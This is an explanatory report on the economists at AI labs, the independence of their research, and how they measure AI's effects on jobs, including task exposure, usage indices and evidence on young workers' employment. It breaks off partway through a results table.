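# Chief economists at AI labs and their claims about jobs and growth

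## Who are the economists at AI labs, and how independent is their research?

Several companies that build large AI models employ economists to study how the technology affects work, wages and output. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, created a chief economist post in October 2024. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has an economics team whose head now holds the same title. Google had a chief economist long before either company existed, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, hired its own economist in 2026. These economists publish papers, release data on how customers use the models, fund professors elsewhere and give many interviews. They can see what a very large number of people ask AI to do, which university economists mostly cannot. They are also paid by companies whose sales and regulation depend partly on what the public believes about AI and jobs.

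Most of their work on jobs takes the task-based view, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks that AI can affect in different ways. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive model of the US economy in 2030, uses a nurse as its example. AI leaves some of the nurse's tasks unchanged, assists with some, does others outright, and creates a few new ones. Economists usually take their lists of tasks from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI for them. Automation means AI does a task in a worker's place, and augmentation means AI helps a worker do it.

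Whether a model automates or augments work depends on whose job one looks at. At a Harvard forum in September 2026, the economist Jason Furman asked Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, how to classify a model that replaced Furman's research assistant. McCrory answered that it would do both, augmenting Furman and displacing the assistant, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). A record of Furman's conversations with the model would show only the augmentation.

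High exposure also doesn't mean that jobs will disappear. Suppose AI cuts the hours needed for a graphic design by a tenth, and the price falls by a tenth too. The effect on designers' total hours then depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, customers buy about 20% more designs and total hours rise by about 8%. With the same exposure but an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 5% more designs and total hours fall by between 5% and 6%.

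Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, uses the task-based view to argue that whole occupations seldom vanish. In a 2025 World Economic Forum podcast he gave the example of a groundskeeper, whose tasks include running powered equipment, recognising trees, pruning, fertilising and raking. He said a firm could in principle automate each of these tasks, but automating all of them would not be profitable. He also cited the economist James Bessen's finding that only one occupation in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had since disappeared. He then raised a harder case for his argument, AT&T's introduction of automatic telephone switching in the 1920s, which eliminated the work of the women who connected calls by hand. The economists Feigenbaum and Gross found no harm to women's employment overall, but some of the operators left the labour force and others took lower pay.

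### Who holds the posts

OpenAI (2024) named Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji its first chief economist on 22 October 2024. Chatterji is a professor of business and public policy at Duke University. Before joining OpenAI, he was chief economist of the US Commerce Department and then, in the Biden White House, ran the $52 billion CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American semiconductor manufacturing. He also ran for state treasurer of North Carolina in 2020, winning the primary and taking more than two million votes in the general election, according to his Stanford Data Science biography, *Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji*.

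OpenAI asked him to study growth and job creation, the effects of building AI infrastructure, long-term trends in the labour market and ways to help workers benefit. The same announcement said the work would help OpenAI serve its developers and help businesses grow, so the brief was commercial as well as scholarly from the first day. Chatterji has described it as loose. When he asked whether there was a job description, he recalled in iCapital's *The Bridge Ep 018, Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI*, the answer was in effect that he should write one. He set up three groups, for the future of work, for the adoption of AI by businesses, and for what he calls the AGI economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.)

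OpenAI did some economics before he arrived, in a team called AGI Readiness under the policy researcher Miles Brundage. When Brundage left that same month, OpenAI disbanded the team and put its economists under new management, Fortune (2024) reported. The present group calls itself small and warned in OpenAI's *The "How" and "Why"* that it could not "serve as the sole source of truth."

McCrory is the senior economist at Anthropic. His title was "head of economics" in April 2026, when Marketplace's *Anthropic's head of economics answers our questions about AI* (2026) aired, and he appeared at Harvard as chief economist in September. His team's best-known product is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. The team belongs to the Anthropic Institute, a research arm under co-founder Jack Clark, the company's Head of Public Benefit. Anthropic set up the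 Institute to bring its economists together with the people who stress-test its models and those who study the models' social effects. Sarah Heck heads a separate organisation that handles the company's lobbying and policy work.

Two other economists joined when the Institute opened. Anton Korinek, on leave from the University of Virginia, leads work on how very powerful AI could change the nature of economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who previously studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, has the job of connecting economics research to model training and development at Anthropic. Her role may be the more unusual one because it gives her a way to influence the models as well as describe their effects.

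Google's arrangement is older and more openly a business function. Hal Varian, a Berkeley economist who began working with the company in 2002, became known there for his work on its advertising auctions. His successor, Curto Millet, joined in 2011 from NERA Economic Consulting, where he had worked on European competition cases. Curto Millet reports to Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to a World Economic Forum profile. On the podcast he listed four missions, which together make him partly an advocate: understanding the macroeconomy, improving business decisions, dealing with antitrust and regulation, and "thought leadership," which now mostly means AI. He added that he does not comment on the macroeconomy in public.

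In January 2026 DeepMind advertised for a Chief AGI Economist in London, to study scarcity and the distribution of power and resources after AGI arrives. Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026) quoted the advertisement at length. The work would include agent-based models, simulations in which many artificial buyers, sellers and workers follow set rules and the researcher observes the results. In May the behavioural economist Alex Imas announced that he had joined as Director of AGI Economics, on the team of DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026) relies on Imas's own post on X, which is good enough evidence for the hiring itself. His title differs from the advertised one, so he may not have filled exactly that post.

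More than one part of Microsoft studies the economics of AI. Michael Schwarz was the company's chief economist in 2023. By 2025, Microsoft Research was studying how people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant at work, and a separate AI Economy Institute was estimating how widely AI had spread in different countries.

### Money and advice from outside

Both Anthropic and OpenAI pay outside economists, on rather different terms.

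Anthropic (2025) launched its Economic Futures Program on 27 June 2025, a few weeks after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made headlines by warning that entry-level office jobs could disappear. The program funds research, holds policy meetings and supports data collection. Its research awards ranged from $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 of free Claude use, and Anthropic asked winners to present and share their findings within six months. People could also present policy proposals at symposia held with Georgetown University in Washington and the London School of Economics.

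In June 2026 Anthropic committed a far larger sum, $200 million, to an Economic Futures Research Fund. In an essay that Fortune (2026) reported alongside the commitment, Amodei, its chief executive, called for better data on displacement, incentives to keep people employed and, if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, something like a universal basic income. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) followed in July. It lists five research areas and gives priority to two of them, how AI affects workers inside firms and how to equip people for the transition. Because the fund is meant for testing interventions, it starts from a premise that is reasonable but is also Amodei's own: that disruption is coming and society should prepare for it.

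Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council is smaller. It began in 2025 with ten members, including Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, Oeindrila Dube of the University of Chicago and John Horton of MIT, according to Enterprise AI World's *The Anthropic Economic Advisory Council Offers Expertise Regarding AI's Impact*. Korinek, another member, described the job to Hendrick (2025), in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*, as giving guidance on research and feedback on the company's assessments of its economic impact. Nothing in that description lets the council block a report or require one. Korinek took no pay for the role, to keep his independence as a researcher, and joined the company's staff less than a year later. The move was not improper, but it shows how easily an outside adviser can become an employee in such a small field.

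OpenAI's counterpart is the Economic Research Exchange, which opened in June 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Each project gets $25,000 for the lead researcher and $7,500 a month for an assistant, or about $70,000 for a six-month study. The main attraction is access to OpenAI's usage data. Researchers keep control of study design and analysis, according to the call for proposals (OpenAI, 2026), but they work under a non-disclosure agreement, share interim findings with OpenAI's economists and must go through an "agreed OpenAI review path" to publish. The stated purposes of the review are accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context." The first three are ordinary conditions for handling a company's private data, but "appropriate context" is vaguer, and a company could interpret it broadly.

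OpenAI's call does include hard questions, such as which occupations are losing work to AI, who is failing to benefit from it, and whether it concentrates markets and makes firms dependent on a few platforms. The first group of researchers, which OpenAI lists by name, includes established academics such as Edward Miguel of Berkeley and Anders Humlum of Chicago, who would risk their reputations if they let a sponsor edit their conclusions.

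### The Cunningham dispute

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of its economics team had quit. Four people spoke to WIRED anonymously, according to Landymore's *Closed Book*. Some of them said the company preferred to publicise flattering results, such as its finding that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Tom Cunningham, one of the economics team members who quit, left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm," according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

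Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message, seen by WIRED, that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. But he added that OpenAI was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world," so people expected it "to take agency for the outcomes." Rob Friedlander, an OpenAI spokesperson, publicly denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji.

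Some of this is on the record, including Kwon's message and Friedlander's denial. Tom Cunningham's staff page at METR, the nonprofit where he now evaluates AI models, confirms that he was an economist on OpenAI's team and co-wrote its research on how people use ChatGPT. Brundage had complained earlier, in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, that he wanted "more freedom to publish." He explained that so many people now reviewed OpenAI's output, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. In the same post, he called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work.

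The central allegation, that OpenAI held back findings because they were bad for business, rests on the anonymous sources and a farewell message that Cunningham never published. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* identifies a paper that the company stopped or softened. Without one, an outsider cannot tell suppression from the caution of a large company with many reviewers. Either can leave the public seeing only some of the findings, without knowing how the company chose them.

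Kwon concedes in the message that OpenAI's position in the market affects how it handles research, which was much of Cunningham's complaint. According to WIRED, as cited by Gizmodo, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who built his reputation on damage control for Bill Clinton and later for Airbnb and Coinbase. An economist who reports to Lehane may still write whatever the data support, but the arrangement is unlikely to reassure sceptics.

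Chatterji does talk about the downside. In the iCapital interview, he said he worried most about people starting their careers, and he praised a Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, that points to AI as a cause of weaker hiring among the young. He also said the evidence was not definitive, as plenty of economists with no stake in OpenAI would say.

Bias can favour bad news as well as good. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation written in its favour. If he is right, a frightening jobs forecast helps Anthropic as much as a cheerful one helps OpenAI. Sacks had his own reasons for making the accusation, and it is hard to prove because it concerns motive. But readers who discount OpenAI's optimism because of who paid for it should examine Anthropic's warnings just as closely.

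### What protection there is

Open data is the most useful safeguard available because it lets outsiders check the work. Anthropic releases datasets with its Economic Index, and OpenAI publishes a series called Signals, but each company sets limits on its data. The consumer part of Signals draws on a sample of messages from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, and business accounts appear in a separate series. OpenAI has also ruled out sharing conversations with Exchange researchers under any circumstances. This protects users, but it means that outsiders must trust how the company sorts conversations into kinds of work. Economists who want to see more than the company has chosen to release must sign an agreement.

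Academic partners also help keep the research independent, because they bring their own standards and reputations. OpenAI has part-time economists in residence from Northwestern, Carnegie Mellon and Wharton. Anthropic works with the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute on methods and has had outsiders review its scenario model. Professors who depend on a lab for data have a reason to stay on good terms with it, though tenured professors have less reason to do so than the lab's own employees.

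Disclaimers are the easiest way to protect independence, but the least effective. In the slides for *Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek told a Bank of England audience that his views were his own and came from research at Virginia. *The future of the firm*, an essay by two OpenAI employees, Asirvatham and Mokski, carries a similar note and is hosted on OpenAI's website. Anthropic attached one to policy proposals from outsiders that it published. Readers can tell from these notes that they shouldn't take the contents for company policy, but the notes don't affect which work gets written or released.

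Anthropic has another check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of the company's board. Its trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair and Nobel laureate, has joined the trust, and Anthropic expects him to advise on its economic research. Someone of his standing who holds no equity could object forcefully if the company buried a finding. But the trust oversees the company as a whole and is not responsible for reviewing papers.

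McCrory has been unusually direct about the conflict. At the Harvard forum he said he wanted to use economics to help Anthropic understand "the public benefit versus commercial trade-offs" in its decisions. One project is meant to find out whether the company can practise directed technical change, which means steering innovation toward tools that complement workers rather than replace them. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said. He also said he expected AI to widen inequality, because the people who adopt it tend to be better paid already. These remarks show that Anthropic does not require him to sound optimistic in public. His independence would face a harder test if his team found that steering Claude toward complementing workers was possible but reduced sales, because Anthropic's management would then decide both what to do and how much to publish.

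A public body such as the UK's AI Economics Institute does not face that choice because it has no model to sell. It would still need to study usage records, which the companies hold.

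## How do the labs measure AI's effect on work?

The labs began studying AI's effect on jobs before they had much usage data. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania released *GPTs are GPTs*, which estimated how much American work a language model could speed up. The labs have since started counting the kinds of requests their customers make. OpenAI has also tried to predict which occupations will shrink or grow, which involves much more guesswork than counting requests.

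### Rating what AI could do

*GPTs are GPTs*, by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, rates each task in O\*NET by whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs, without making the result worse. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, both made these judgments. A task scores 1 if the model alone could save that much time, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic later borrowed this scale. The study found that about 80% of US workers were in occupations where a model could affect at least a tenth of the tasks, and about 19% were in occupations where it could affect at least half.

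Employers may be slow to use AI even for tasks with a high rating. For example, Eloundou's team gave the top score to authorising drug refills for pharmacies. Anthropic agreed with the rating but had never seen Claude do the task. Legal limits, missing software and the need for someone to check the output can all delay use for years.

Similar exercises have a poor record as forecasts. Anthropic cites a well-known attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad. It classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later employment in most of them was still growing healthily.

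The ratings are also old, describing the models of early 2023, yet both Anthropic and OpenAI built their 2026 measures on them. Their age has mattered less than one might expect, at least for Claude, since tasks rated 0 made up only 3% of its use across four editions of the Anthropic Economic Index.

### Counting what people ask for

Suppose someone asks Claude to fix faulty code. If the conversation is included in the Index's sample, Anthropic anonymises the transcript and has Claude identify which O\*NET task it most resembles, in this case probably modifying software to correct errors. Claude also assesses whether the user wanted help with work, coursework or private life, how much Claude decided for itself in the conversation, and whether it succeeded. Anthropic's economists analyse the totals without reading the conversations. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff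 and colleagues (2026) found more than 3,000 different work tasks on the chat service Claude.ai in November 2025. Correcting software errors accounted for 6% of use.

Claude also classifies how the user worked with it into five patterns. Anthropic counts two of them as automation. In the "directive" pattern, the user hands over a task with little further discussion, and in the "feedback loop", the user sends back corrections. The other three count as augmentation: refining a piece of work together, learning about a subject, and having Claude check something. Automation and augmentation can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, which another reader could easily classify as refining it together.

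On Claude.ai, the lead has shifted between augmentation and automation. Appel and colleagues classified 56% of conversations as augmentation and 41% as automation in January 2025. By August automation was slightly ahead, at about 49% to 47%, and in November augmentation led again, 52% to 45%. They suggested that new features such as memory and file creation had encouraged people to work more interactively, but still thought the underlying trend was toward automation. In February 2026 augmentation stood at 53%, according to the trade publication PPC Land. A company could therefore truthfully say that its chatbot is used mostly for augmentation or mostly for automation, depending on the month it chose.

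Businesses can build Claude into their own software through an API, a programming interface. Anthropic (2025) classed 77% of this use as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. That makes sense, because when a program sends Claude a thousand invoices to sort, no person is there to discuss them.

In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that automation had fallen sharply in the API data. PPC Land attributed the fall to how the Index classifies workflows. This is plausible because much of the traffic by then came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which breaks one job into many small calls that the classifier labels separately. The fall probably doesn't mean that businesses had gone back to having people direct the work.

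The sixth and latest edition came out in June 2026, with changes meant to account for such agents. Anthropic (2026) replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling and began recording what each conversation produced. In chat and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, 93% of conversations produced something the classifier could identify. Explanations were the most common result, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%.

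The June edition also compared how much autonomy Claude had in different products, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code even when the kind of work was the same. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat and Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. The Index's measure of automation therefore depends partly on product design.

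All these numbers depend on Claude's reading of its own conversations. Appel and colleagues compared their measures with outside benchmarks and concluded that the measures were directionally accurate. This supports broad comparisons, such as between chat and Claude Code, more than exact percentages. The success rates need the most caution because Claude is assessing its own work.

### From tasks to occupations

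Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory used the Index to calculate observed exposure, which Anthropic introduced in 2026 as a measure of the risk that AI will displace workers. A task counts only if it was feasible under the 2023 ratings and Claude gets enough work-related requests for it. Fully automated use gets full weight, and augmentation gets half. They then average the task scores for each occupation, weighted by the time each task takes.

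In an imaginary job with three tasks, Claude automates one that takes up half the working week, assists with another that takes up 30%, and isn't used for the third. The job's observed exposure is 50% plus half of 30%, or 65%. Counting the assisted task at half weight is a judgement call. The score would be 50% if that task counted for nothing and 80% if it counted fully.

Observed exposure is far lower than the 2023 ratings. Those ratings put computer and mathematical occupations at 94%, but Anthropic found that Claude covered only 33% of their tasks. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers were at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, scored zero.

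As a check, Massenkoff and McCrory compared their scores with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' job projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. The 2023 ratings alone showed no such link. This is a weak test because it compares one prediction with another. They also note that the government's past projections added little predictive value beyond extending existing trends.

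Programmers may rank first partly because so many of them use Claude. Anthropic reported that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. By contrast, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that programming accounted for only about 4% of messages. More than 70% of use was unrelated to work, and the most common request at work was for help with writing.

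*Working with AI* (2025) gives another ranking of occupations, based on 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues had a model classify both what the user was trying to do and what Copilot did. For example, when a user asks how to print a document, the user is operating office equipment and Copilot is teaching. The researchers matched these activities to occupations and adjusted for how well Copilot performed and how much of each activity it could handle. Interpreters and translators ranked highest.

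Many news reports treated Microsoft's ranking as a list of endangered jobs, a reading Tomlinson's team had warned against in the paper. The team gave the example of cash machines, which took over a central part of bank tellers' work but also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. Anthropic (2026) also warns that the Index reflects how people use Claude, not the labour market as a whole.

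Most of these studies lack data on users' occupations, a problem that combining every company's records wouldn't solve. When a marketer asks Claude to fix a web page, the request adds to the observed exposure of programmers. In the June survey that Anthropic ran alongside the Index, managers made up 23% of the roughly 9,700 respondents whose answers it could link to their usage, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions.

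In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) studied more than 800,000 work-related messages from the individual accounts of US users who had stated their department or role when signing up for ChatGPT Business. A model matched each message to an O\*NET activity, and the researchers compared that activity with the sender's occupation. The study covered eight groups, including engineering, finance, legal and sales.

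The paper found that 16.8% of messages concerned tasks from another occupation and 21.8% concerned tasks from the sender's own. The remaining 61.5% were generic, such as writing an email or scheduling a meeting. Excluding generic messages, the share concerning other occupations' tasks was 43.5% overall, 77% among people in customer experience and 75% among those in design. Marketing and engineering tasks appeared most often in messages from people in other occupations.

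Observed exposure is hard to interpret because heavy use of AI for programming tasks might mean that programmers are delegating their work or that people in other jobs have started writing small scripts. In the second case, some of the work is new, and no programmer would have done it.

One weakness of the 16.8% figure is that it depends on what counts as generic, which Chin and Richmond decided partly by rule and partly by hand. They also treated work as outside a person's job if O\*NET didn't list it there, although many designers wrote marketing copy long before ChatGPT. They acknowledge that they can't tell how people would have divided their work without AI, whether people used the AI's answers, or how much time it saved them.

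### OpenAI's four groups of jobs

None of these counts shows whether employers will want fewer people. To get closer to an answer, Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, considers exposure along with whether the work needs a human and whether customers would buy more of it if it became cheaper. The framework sorts 921 occupations, covering nearly all US employment, into four groups.

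| Group | Share of jobs | What puts an occupation there |
|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | High exposure, little need for a human, and demand that may not grow enough to offset the labour saved |
| Reorganising | 24% | High exposure and a strong need for a human, but demand that grows too little |
| Growing with AI | 12% | High exposure and demand that could grow enough to support more work |
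| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear direction in the short term |

The label "reorganising" understates the possible job losses in the second group. Richmond expects these jobs to still need people but says that employment in them may decline. The first and second groups, where the framework points to possible losses, together make up 42% of jobs.

A job can need a human for legal, personal or physical reasons. Court reporters rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but in most jurisdictions the law requires a person to certify the transcript. Teachers have to be in the room. Richmond did not count mere preference, such as that of the many callers who would rather talk to a human customer service representative.

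How demand affects employment depends on its elasticity, as in the earlier example of graphic design. Suppose AI makes workers 10% more productive and the price of what they produce falls by 10%. With an elasticity of 0.8, customers buy 8% more. Dividing 1.08 by 1.10 gives 0.98, so the employer needs about 2% fewer workers. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 15% more and employment rises by nearly 5%.

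That result assumes that employers pass the saving on to customers. If they keep half of it and cut the price by 5%, sales rise by only 7.5% even at an elasticity of 1.5, and employment falls by about 2%. The jobs that are supposed to grow will therefore do so only if there is enough competition to push prices down, and the framework doesn't measure competition.

OpenAI relied on its own model, GPT-5.4, to work out which jobs its models threaten. To get the elasticities, Richmond gave GPT-5.4 a profile of each occupation and asked how demand for the occupation's output would change over two to three years if the price fell by 10% and the quality stayed the same. (The appendix names a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini.) Richmond also used GPT-5.4 to classify which occupations need a human.

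Richmond compared some of the answers with published research and found them largely consistent. But for teachers, the model gave elasticities between 0.3 and 0.45, while a study in Wisconsin had found 0.72. The gap makes little difference to the prediction for teachers, because all three numbers are well below 1. For an occupation the model puts at 0.8, however, an underestimate of the same size could mean predicting a decline in employment where there would be growth.

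Richmond also checked the framework against ChatGPT records and reported that use was about three times higher in the high-risk group than in jobs facing less immediate change. But Richmond's measure of actual use, also called observed exposure, was nearly the same for jobs at higher risk (23.8%) and jobs expected to grow (22.7%). Actual use divided by theoretical exposure was between 22% and 31% in all four groups. ChatGPT use mostly follows the old exposure ratings, which the framework was meant to improve on.

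OpenAI's observed exposure also differs from Anthropic's. Richmond compares a task's share of work-related ChatGPT use with its share of American working time, and treats the task as fully covered when the two match. If Americans used ChatGPT for only a minute a year, but spread that minute across tasks in the same proportions as their work, every exposed task would count as fully covered. The measure can therefore rank occupations, but its level is a poor guide to how much of anyone's work involves AI. Richmond plans to index later editions to the present level to show relative growth.

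Unemployment hasn't tracked the four groups so far either. Between early 2024 and early 2026, the rate rose by 0.6 percentage points in jobs with less immediate change and by 0.3 points in each of the other three groups.

In the report, Richmond describes the groups as a map of where pressure may appear, not as forecasts of job losses. Richmond also calls elasticity the "least directly observed object" in the framework and acknowledges that the method leaves out some effects on wages and on other occupations. The method may also overstate the risk, because automating part of a job can make the rest of it more valuable.

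Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which shares its title with Microsoft's study, uses interviews to find out what employers do with the time AI saves. Nathan Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, a distinction that chat logs wouldn't show. All 58 companies use Claude, so the interviews leave out businesses that decided against it.

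## Is AI causing the white-collar job losses that Dario Amodei warned of?

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. By late 2026 nothing on that scale had happened in the US. But young people's employment was weakening in the jobs most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

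### What Amodei has said since

Amodei told Axios only that these losses could happen, and Axios reported no calculation behind the numbers. He described one possible future in which the economy grows by 10% a year while a fifth of people have no job. He also suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models would go to the government for redistribution.

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, was bleaker. He called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and expected it to displace people from less skilled work first, then more skilled work, perhaps leaving a lasting underclass with no jobs or very low pay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

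By May Amodei sounded more hopeful, as Lichtenberg (2026) described in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. He was invoking the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal.

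If workers become ten times as productive, they all stay employed only if customers want ten times as much output. If customers want five times as much, employers need half as many workers. Demand for software might conceivably grow tenfold, but few companies would want ten times as many audits.

In June Amodei returned to his warnings, arguing that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and calling for wage insurance among other remedies. His May and January positions conflict less than they seem to. AI can make a worker ten times as productive only while it can't do the last tenth of the job, and the January essay is about what happens once it can.

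### McCrory's case that it hasn't happened

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's own head of economics, published an essay on X arguing that AI had not materially raised US unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, called it a rebuttal in "sharp tension" with Amodei's warnings. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there was roughly one job opening for each unemployed person, and layoffs were at pre-pandemic levels. McCrory did not expect AI to make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now", and his prediction has held so far. HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) that unemployment was 4.0% in November, although payrolls shrank slightly.

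McCrory also compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates with workers in less exposed jobs. Unemployment had not risen in the first group relative to the second. This is a better test than the national rate because a general boom or slump would affect both groups. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, who don't work for an AI company, got a similar result. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, published by Brookings, reported that the share of workers in highly exposed jobs had stayed steady since ChatGPT's release and that exposure among the unemployed was not increasing.

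Both comparisons can miss people at the start of their careers. US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked isn't counted under any occupation. A graduate who settles for bar work counts as employed in an unexposed job.

McCrory explains the calm by saying that AI still depends on skilled people. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) reports his estimate that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. But he called its abilities "stubbornly jagged", meaning strong at some tasks and weak at others. People who know a subject well succeed with Claude more often and recover better from its mistakes. If Claude could do the work alone, he reasoned, the user's skill would matter much less.

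He added that no occupation in O\*NET has had all its tasks taken over by Claude. This is weaker evidence against job losses than it sounds, because if AI does 40% of the work of a ten-person team, the employer may need only six people even though no one's job has been fully automated.

McCrory conceded that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had softened over the past year, though he thought it hard to separate AI's effect from those of the post-pandemic slowdown, tighter monetary policy and remote work. His theory suggests why beginners might suffer first. If AI rewards expertise, people who haven't yet acquired any have the least to gain. He also said at Harvard that he expected AI to widen inequality, which is consistent with this theory.

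McCrory conceded the most about AI that automates innovation itself. If AI systems start improving their successors, standard economic models allow for explosive change of the kind Amodei fears. He thought that a few hard-to-automate tasks, in research or software production for example, might still limit the pace.

### Chatterji's case that exposure is not replacement

Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, has mostly argued that people read too much into what AI could do. At a conference in February 2026, he said the year's biggest story would be closing the gap between what models can do and how people use them. Workers gave AI tasks that were too small, such as a web search, or far too big, according to Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026). That gap may be one reason so few jobs have been lost. But OpenAI earns money by closing the gap, so its existence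 now offers little reassurance about jobs in 2030.

In his April introduction to Richmond's jobs transition framework, Chatterji wrote that exposure alone was "too blunt a measure" to predict near-term disruption, as Kollmeyer reported in *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*. Richmond wrote that in the longer term AI might make some kinds of work so cheap and abundant that job losses became more likely, and that it was "unclear how quickly that will unfold."

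At the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra in June, Chatterji said that his father, also an economist, brought a personal computer into his office in 1985. It looked like a threat to his father's job, but it freed him from punch cards and mainframes and made him more productive. People who punched cards for a living may not have benefited in the same way.

Chatterji also told the central bankers that software development jobs had not fallen as many people predicted, according to 杨's *AI会带来失业？*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In March, the French statistics office, INSEE (2026), had reported signs of falling employment over the previous two years in the sectors most exposed to AI, above all computer programming, while the value of programming output was rising in both France and the US. Both accounts could be right, because many developers work outside the programming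 industry. But if AI were replacing programmers, one would expect output to rise while employment fell, and a slump in demand would not normally have that effect.

### Young workers at American firms

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the 2023 ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, and compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

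Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young people's employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones. This is the headline figure, up from 15% a year earlier. Nearly half of the gap reflects growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19% of the exposed jobs disappeared.

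Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample grew by about 6%. Employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but young people weren't leaving those jobs any faster.

Amodei's second prediction, unemployment of 10% to 20%, would almost certainly require heavy job losses among experienced workers as well as entry-level ones. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them held jobs in the two most exposed groups in 2022. If the whole economy looked like this, half of those jobs vanished and everyone who lost one stayed unemployed, unemployment would rise by less than three percentage points, from 4% to below 7%. Including entry-level workers older than 25 would raise that figure, but almost certainly not to 10%.

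It is harder to establish whether AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, this time at firms they could follow from 2018, and adjusted for other possible causes.

| Adjusted for | How far young workers' employment growth lagged in the most exposed jobs (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 3.6 |
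| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 4.6 |
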